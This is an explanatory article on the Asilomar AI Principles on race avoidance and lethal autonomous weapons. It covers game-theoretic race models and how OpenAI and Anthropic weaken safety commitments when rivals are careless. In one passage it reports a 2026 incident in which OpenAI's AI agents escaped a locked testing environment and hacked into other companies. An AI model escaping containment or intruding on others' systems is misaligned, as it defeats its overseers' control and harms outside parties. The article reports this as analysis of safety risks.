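# The Asilomar AI Principles on Race Avoidance and the AI Arms Race

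## The text of Principles 5 and 18 and how they were adopted

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drew them up with the participants of a conference it held at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in January 2017. Two of the principles deal with races. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", concerns developers who might skimp on safety to beat one another, and Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", concerns weapons that choose and attack people on their own.

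### The conference and the drafting

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded FLI in 2014. Its Asilomar meeting ran from 5 to 8 January 2017. The programme, published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), covered automation and jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and law and ethics. The attendee list has about 150 names, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Elon Musk, who also helped pay for the event. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, also attended. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals, so some attendees later had to decide what Principle 5 required of them as competitors.

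In February 1975, about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, also met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA research, which they had voluntarily suspended. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces FLI's method to that meeting. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the 1975 recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, but the 2017 principles name no funder or regulator who might do the same for AI.

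According to FLI's own account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and reduced it to a set of principles by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the people coming to the conference and revised the set based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups worked through the new version, adding several principles, improving others, and in several cases writing competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on how far they supported each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

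Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, thought the exercise was valuable because it consolidated earlier lists, such as those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he called the result a "meta-analysis" of those lists.

A 90% threshold is demanding, but it also favours wording that few people mind, which probably explains some of the vagueness in both race principles. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, describes most of the draft as "generic platitudes", though it also reports that some tables argued almost to the point of blows. The percentage measures agreement among people FLI had invited, and Blue and Hogan object that such a process gives the public principles that technical experts have already settled.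 (Their figure of more than 1,000 participants is hard to reconcile with FLI's list.) The choice of guests was a particular problem for principles about races, because any effort to defuse an international race would need the help of Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Most attendees were American or European, and Slate Star Codex recalls them realising that they lacked comparable contacts among researchers in China and Russia.

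FLI then opened the principles for anyone to sign. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), a statement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute whose founders took part. FLI's page for the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720 signatures. FLI's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons has about six times as many, 34,378 according to *FLI Open Letters*. People sign by filling in a web form. The principles don't bind signatories or require them to report on what they do, and the text provides no way to judge or penalise a breach.

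(A newer document has a confusingly similar name. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, set out principles from a different conference at the same site.)

### Principle 5: Race Avoidance

The whole of Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

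Principle 5 addresses "teams", a word broad enough to cover a company, a university laboratory or a government project, although FLI's own commentary treats the principle as one about companies. The principle sets no threshold of size or capability, so on its face it applies as much to a start-up with a photo-sorting app as to a frontier AI laboratory.

Principles 5 and 18 both use the verb "should", while Principles 21 and 22 use the stronger "must". Under Principle 21, risks from AI "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts", and Principle 22 uses "must" for systems that improve or copy themselves.

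"Actively cooperate" is the most demanding phrase in Principle 5, because a team could avoid corner-cutting by keeping up its own testing while ignoring everybody else. The wording is broad enough to cover sharing test results, agreeing on a minimum set of tests before any team releases a system, or warning one another of dangerous failures. Under Principle 4, researchers should have "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency", and Lin would have merged the two principles. He added that such a culture would be hard to build, because AI draws people from many fields and has no common training, licence or professional code.

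The teams are to avoid corner-cutting, which here means testing or protecting a system less than a developer would choose to if no rival were close behind. The comparison comes from economics. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. Such development includes testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Suppose a company would test a new model for six months if it had no competitors, but tests it for two because a rival is about to launch. It has cut a corner, even if two months of testing satisfies every law in force. A careless company with no competitors may be more dangerous, but it isn't cutting corners in this sense,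 because no race caused its carelessness.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can see how long a company tested a model but not how long it would have tested without rivals. To show that a company cut a corner, they need evidence of its reasons or a comparison with its own earlier practice or promises.

The phrase "safety standards" raises a similar difficulty because it implies that standards exist, but Principle 5 specifies none. Principle 6 comes closest, stating that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", but it includes no test for whether a system meets that description. Teams could therefore satisfy the wording of Principle 5 by agreeing on a low standard and keeping to it.

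The principle also doesn't make anyone responsible for enforcement. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the AI professor Susan Craw said that policing it would be difficult, except perhaps "by people accepting the principle". The principle mentions only cooperation, although, according to Slate Star Codex, discussion at the conference had suggested a need for regulation if rival teams within one country were likely to skip safety tests, and for cooperation if the rivals were in different countries.

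Under Principle 5, developers should work together to keep their safety standards up, but they need not slow down or stop competing. The word "race" appears only in the heading. Two companies may hire each other's staff, spend all they can on computing power and release models as fast as they can, and still comply as long as they cooperate on safety standards. This makes the principle easier for a company to accept, but it also means that a fast race is not in itself evidence that the principle has failed.

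### Principle 18: AI Arms Race

Principle 18 is shorter: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

The heading of Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", could cover military AI of every kind, or any national contest over the technology, but the principle's text covers only lethal autonomous weapons. FLI confirmed this narrow reading within two months in a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), which states that the principle "specifically addresses lethal autonomous weapons" and that the risks of companies racing belong under Race Avoidance. Readers needed this clarification. Lin, for example, when asked about Principle 5, answered that it was "probably good to avoid an arms race", using the vocabulary of Principle 18.

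An arms race is a build-up of weapons in which each side arms because the other does. Scholars of international relations often use a stricter definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) relies on criteria from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for countries with roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, and who required that the build-up come from their rivalry and not from domestic pressures. Wallace also distinguished arms races from routine military modernisation. The article argues that military AI does not meet this stricter definition because spending on it is too low. Even under the looser definition, a country that built autonomous weapons for use against its own population, with no rival in mind, would not be in an arms race, and Principle 18 would not apply.

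The sentence also doesn't specify who should avoid a race. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that this bothered him because the principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He pointed out that a race involves two sides, and each can blame the other while improving its own weapons. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the conference, agreed that a race should be avoided, but thought that whether it can be avoided might be a much harder question. He thought the principle would be useful mainly for getting countries to discuss the matter at all.

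### Which weapons count

Principle 18 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon", but three other FLI documents do, one from before the conference and two from after it. FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signatories promised to take no part in making or using such weapons, repeats that phrase almost word for word and adds the moral rule that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. The announcement of the pledge, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, by Conn (2018), defines the weapons most fully, as those that can identify, target and kill a person without a person having made the final decision to authorise lethal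 force.

Three cases show where the boundary runs.

The 2015 letter gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches an area for people who match set criteria and kills those it finds. This is a lethal autonomous weapon under every version of the definition. A human writes the criteria and launches the quadcopter, but the machine determines who meets them.

A remotely piloted drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because its operator picks the target. The 2015 letter excludes such drones and cruise missiles because humans make all the targeting decisions, and the 2018 announcement excludes "today's drones, which are under human control".

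The third case is a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, which the two documents exclude for different reasons. It may well select and engage its targets without human intervention, so it fits the 2015 letter's general description of an autonomous weapon, but the letter proposed banning only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Under the 2018 announcement, the system isn't a lethal autonomous weapon at all, because "lethal" implies killing a human and the system targets only missiles. Since Principle 18 also uses the word "lethal", the same reasoning applies, and a race to build better missile defences falls outside the principle.

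A weapon can be "offensive" without being "lethal". A drone that hunts unmanned radar stations by itself is offensive, so the ban proposed in the 2015 letter could cover it, but it isn't lethal on the 2018 reading. The two texts may also differ on cases where an operator has a few seconds to approve each target that a machine proposes. A person makes the final decision, which is enough under the 2018 announcement, but the 2015 letter leaves unclear whether those few seconds amount to "meaningful human control".

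### What falls between the two sentences

Neither principle fully covers the contest that now gets the most attention, the race between states to build the most capable general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of such a race between the United States and China. Principle 18 does not apply to it, because a general AI system is not a lethal autonomous weapon, even if an army could use it to design some. Principle 5 applies only in part. A national laboratory is a team and should cooperate on safety standards, but the principle does not address the government that funds the laboratory and sets its deadlines. Principle 23 comes closest to covering this case, since it calls for superintelligence to be developed "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". A government that sought dominance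 through AI would violate it. But the principle concerns the purpose of the work, and two governments could each profess the right purpose while racing as fast as they can.

Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety and ethics, soon pointed out how narrow Principle 18 was. He had attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. His comment of 1 February 2017, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, supports the principle, and he had signed the 2015 letter. But the comment argues that people also use AI to compete in economics and politics, and that "AI arms races" in those fields could have results that most people would reject if they could foresee them. In economics, he feared extreme inequality, which might even become biological once the rich could buy brain enhancements. He did not think the principles on shared benefit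 and prosperity would prevent this, since subsistence payments to people who had lost their jobs might be held to satisfy them. In politics, he expected talking machines, as people's constant companions, to steer opinion until humanity split into rival communities with little disagreement inside each.

Hibbard also declined to sign the principles, but for a different reason. They did not require developers to disclose the purpose and means of advanced AI systems. He expected the objection that disclosure would give away a competitive advantage, and answered that the stakes for humanity outweighed that advantage.

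The text supports him on the scope of Principle 18, but his remedy would have been harder to get past the final survey. Nearly everyone at the conference could oppose an arms race in weapons, whereas many of them made their living from economic competition in AI. Lin supported the principles while saying that "competition is good, and an arms race is bad".

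## Why competition might make AI developers cut corners on safety

The argument for Principle 5 has five steps:

1. The first developer to build a new kind of AI system gains more than those who follow.
2. Safety work takes time, so a developer who does less of it is more likely to be first.
3. When a system causes an accident, most of the harm falls on people other than its developer.
4. Each developer therefore does less safety work than all of them would prefer.
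5. By cooperating, developers can do the amount they would all prefer.

An incident in July 2026 shows how one developer's safety failure can harm others. OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident also set OpenAI back, since it paused its own model training, but the other companies had had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

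This conclusion holds only if developers bear some of the harm themselves. If accidents hurt only outsiders, developers would have no selfish reason to want more safety work, and protecting outsiders would require regulation. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to a price war, in which companies would also be better off cooperating. Their customers would then pay more, however, so antitrust law forbids price fixing. Cooperation on safety can benefit the public as well as the companies.

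In Conn's August 2017 discussion of Principle 5, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said that to cut corners on safety is to decide that "My private good takes precedence over the public good". He called this selfishness, and thought that racing at the expense of safety made sense only for someone who expected a disproportionate share of the benefits. Elon Musk, whom Conn also quotes, thought companies had little choice, because if a competitor races and you don't, "they will crush you". A developer that races out of fear might slow down willingly if it could count on its rivals to do the same, while a selfish one would need a penalty or a change of heart.

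### A worked example

In an invented example, two equally capable developers are racing to build the same system, and each chooses to be careful or hurried. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hurried developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a hurried winner causes one 20% of the time. A disaster cancels the prize, and each developer loses an amount D.

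Suppose that D is 50. If both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one hurries, it wins without a disaster 64% of the time (80% of 80%), which is worth 64. It also causes a disaster 16% of the time, so it loses an average of 8 (16% of 50) and can expect 56. Its careful rival wins 20% of the time, which is worth 20, but loses the same 8 and can expect 12. If both hurry, each has a 40% chance of the prize and a 20% chance of losing 50, so each can expect 30.

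| | D = 50 | D = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one hurries | 56 for the hurried, 12 for the careful | 40 for the hurried, −4 for the careful |
| Both hurry | 30 each | 10 each |

When D is 50, hurrying gets a developer 56 instead of 50 if its rival doesn't hurry, and 30 instead of 12 if its rival does. Both developers therefore hurry and get 30, though each would have got 50 if neither had hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off cooperating.

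When D is 150, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful (a payoff of 50 rather than 40), but still does better to hurry if it expects the rival to hurry (10 rather than −4). This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. The game takes this form when D is between 87.5 and 500. Above 500, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

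In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a developer gains by hurrying even when it is sure that its rival will be careful. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, will make it careful. In the assurance game, trust can be enough. With D at 150, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than about 58% likely to be careful. With D at 300, the threshold falls to 19%.

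D includes only the developers' own losses, so every number in the table would stay the same even if a disaster harmed the public a thousand times as much as it harmed the developers.

In July 2026, Axios called the position of the leading AI companies a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still race if it knew that the others were slowing down, whereas in an assurance game it would slow down too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, but the petition doesn't show which game the labs are in, since players in both would welcome a slowdown that bound everyone.

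### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

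A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race, but when *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the change adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the equilibrium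 is complete safety.

With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, *e*, the risk falls to zero.

In the model, a race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the same two-team race, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, and it is also 67% if everyone knows everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Making capabilities public can still be safer than having each team know only its own, when enmity is low and capability matters little.

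The finding about the number of teams also has an exception. Extra teams reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the most capable of many teams is rarely weak.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does or punish one that breaks a promise. The model therefore shows how a race can go wrong, but not whether repeated interaction would prevent it.

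### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, asked what would make it rational for a company to develop AI responsibly when its rival might not. A company should cooperate if the expected value of doing so, given how likely it thinks the rival is to cooperate, exceeds the expected value of defecting. Five conditions make this more likely. In the invented example with D at 50, they would work as follows:

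- **High trust:** each developer thinks it more likely that the other will be careful.
- **Shared upside:** the 50 that each gets when both are careful goes up.
- **Low exposure:** the 12 that a careful developer gets against a hurried one goes up.
- **Low advantage:** the 56 that a hurried developer gets against a careful one goes down.
- **Shared downside:** the 30 that each gets when both hurry goes down.

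A fine for hurrying works through the last two. If the law took 10 from every hurried developer, the payoff of 56 would fall to 46 and the payoff of 30 to 20, turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of 20 would make care the best choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues give much the same explanation for why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

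Companies can also build some of these conditions themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes and report that the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect others to retaliate later. But if AI progress were so fast that one breakthrough decided everything, the others might never get the chance.

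### Newer models and experiments

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models repeated interaction between firms, which the 2013 model left out. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The results fall into three ranges, much like those of the invented example. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

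Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information about rivals. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Both results can be right, because knowledge of a rival's strength is dangerous when a team can only use it to decide how much risk to take, but useful when a firm can use it to detect cheating and respond. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems to fit their situation better.

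Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a model to estimate how much each cause of racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, and the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on one another accounts for most of the rest.

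These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model raced at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. The model also leaves out losses to the public, so it does not show that harm to outsiders matters less than the prize.

Gan's results support the older finding that more competitors make each one race harder. They also raise a problem for Principle 5, under which developers should cooperate on safety standards but need not slow down. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.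 According to Fudan University's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development, Anthropic reasoned similarly and made the pause conditional on verified participation by leading labs in several countries.

Human behaviour also provides some evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealised race between two companies, in which a company advances by 1 point in a round if it works safely and by 1.5 if it works unsafely. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and adjusted their choices to their opponent's last move. This suggests that people's willingness to work safely depends on what a rival does, although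 participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a company.

### Does being first pay, and does safety sell?

All of these models assume a substantial reward for being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a service such as a telephone network gains as more people join. Without them, a leader can't easily keep its customers. But a small advantage to being first may also mean that no company can slow down without being overtaken. Askell and colleagues point out that AI could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies would still have a reason to hurry if the gaps between them were small.

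John Havens of IEEE disputed that safety work holds a developer back. He told Conn that a company that cuts corners is "also cutting innovation", because careful safety work shows how people will use a product and gives them reasons to trust it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar point in September 2026, when six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, he said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

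Havens is probably right about the kinds of safety customers can see. A business won't keep paying for a system that leaks its data or gives wrong answers. But customers can't inspect a complex model for hidden dangers, any more than airline passengers can check aviation software. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in safety that buyers can't judge. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. And a company may lose its lead this month by running a safety test that would pay for itself over five years.

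### Can secretive rivals cooperate?

The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that cooperation would run into trouble with countries and corporations that "have a stake in secrecy". The model of Fudenberg and Koh supports this worry, but rivals need not reveal everything. Gan distinguishes publishing research findings from monitoring safety work. If labs published all their findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings back, and foreign rivals would also see what they published. Monitoring how much computing power each lab spends on safety would reveal no findings, but labs would still compete to get ahead.

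An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposed that developers set up a jointly owned mutual insurance company and use it to police one another, set minimum standards and share safety research. Each member would have a financial reason to report another developer's carelessness, since they would all pay for any accident it caused. However, such an insurer could not cover a catastrophe large enough to ruin all its members.

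### The argument from rivalry with China

A developer may also hurry because it believes its rival would be more dangerous, a motive that Greene's account of corner-cutting as selfishness does not cover. American officials and companies have often argued this way about China. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, saying it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both.

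Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case in most detail. Whoever builds the most capable AI first will shape the rules for its use and may gain a military advantage. An authoritarian government could also use it for repression on a new scale. Chinese developers also appear less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models. If the United States slowed down alone, the less careful country might take the lead. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports, which it thinks could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

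Anthropic competes with these labs, and its evidence is narrower than its conclusion. A lab may test its models without publishing the results, and developers won't necessarily lose control of a model that gives in to malicious users. But Anthropic admits that a close race would weaken safety in both countries, and argues that a comfortable lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The 2013 model supports this argument, because its leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

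A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious. On 26 September 2026, President Trump instead cited the American lead as a reason against caution. He said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China "because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A larger lead could also make the country that is behind more reckless, as happened with participants who were behind in the race experiment.

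Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. In the 2013 model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1 or even above it. It is uncertain whether coming second would be so bad. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute points out that getting the atomic bomb first mattered greatly in the Second World War, but that coming second or third during the Cold War may have mattered much less.

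Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself encourage corner-cutting and raise the risk of conflict. In the invented example with D at 150, a developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be careful will be careful too. If speeches about a ruthless enemy lower that estimate to 40%, it will hurry, and a rival that sees it hurrying will do the same. With D at 50, such talk makes no difference, because both would hurry anyway. The warning therefore matters most if the two countries are in an assurance game and the talk exaggerates the rival's intentions.

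Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, argues that it does exaggerate them. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese labs also have far fewer advanced chips than American ones, so limits on what they can buy, rather than a lack of ambition, may explain their lower spending.

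The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It came out just before an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

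## What AI companies have promised and done under competition

In April 2018, fifteen months after the Asilomar conference, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise went further than Principle 5. The Charter also warned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

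The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but OpenAI has so far not stopped competing with any rival because of it. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. The rival must also be ahead, which is hard to establish in a close race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a rival had an even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would probably have about the same chance.

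OpenAI's leaders now also speak more positively about competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted safety commitments whose force depends on what rival developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have them during development.

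A section headed "Marginal risk" makes an exception. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
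3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

If a rival releases an unprotected model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, weakening OpenAI's filters might add little danger, because a malicious novice could already use the rival's model. The added danger would be greater if OpenAI's model were more capable or easier to get, and small additions from several companies could accumulate.

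The fourth condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but lets it come close. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI's safeguards stood at 8 and the rival's at 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3. The second condition therefore has to be the main limit on any reduction, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Confirmation may also be difficult, because OpenAI can test a model that a rival has released but can't easily inspect one still in the rival's laboratory. The framework covers development as well as releases, though OpenAI's shorter account, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases.

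Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its internal Safety Advisory Group, which considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a careless competitor could make an OpenAI release look more acceptable without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told *Fortune* in April 2025 that the race to the bottom was speeding up and that companies were openly racing to build AI they could not control. His complaint is more about the whole race than about this clause, which at least requires OpenAI to stay safer than the least safe developer.

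### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still barred the company from training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not build them in time, it would have to pause.

The promise was never quite unconditional. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer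 had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone.

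This reasoning has some force, but it leaves out how a pause might affect others. In Gan's model, rivals partly match one lab's slowdown. Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed governments and other companies to act. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high, then releasing anyway, would not have the same effect.

### What Appendix A promises

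Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations in which Anthropic promises more. Two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

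| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
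| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is the situation Principle 5 is about. Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead because the leading companies are so close together. It also will not easily get strong evidence that every relevant competitor, including any in China, is safe.

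In such a race, if Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must still publish an analysis of the competition and of its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument about rivals plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic may also pause when the appendix does not require it to.

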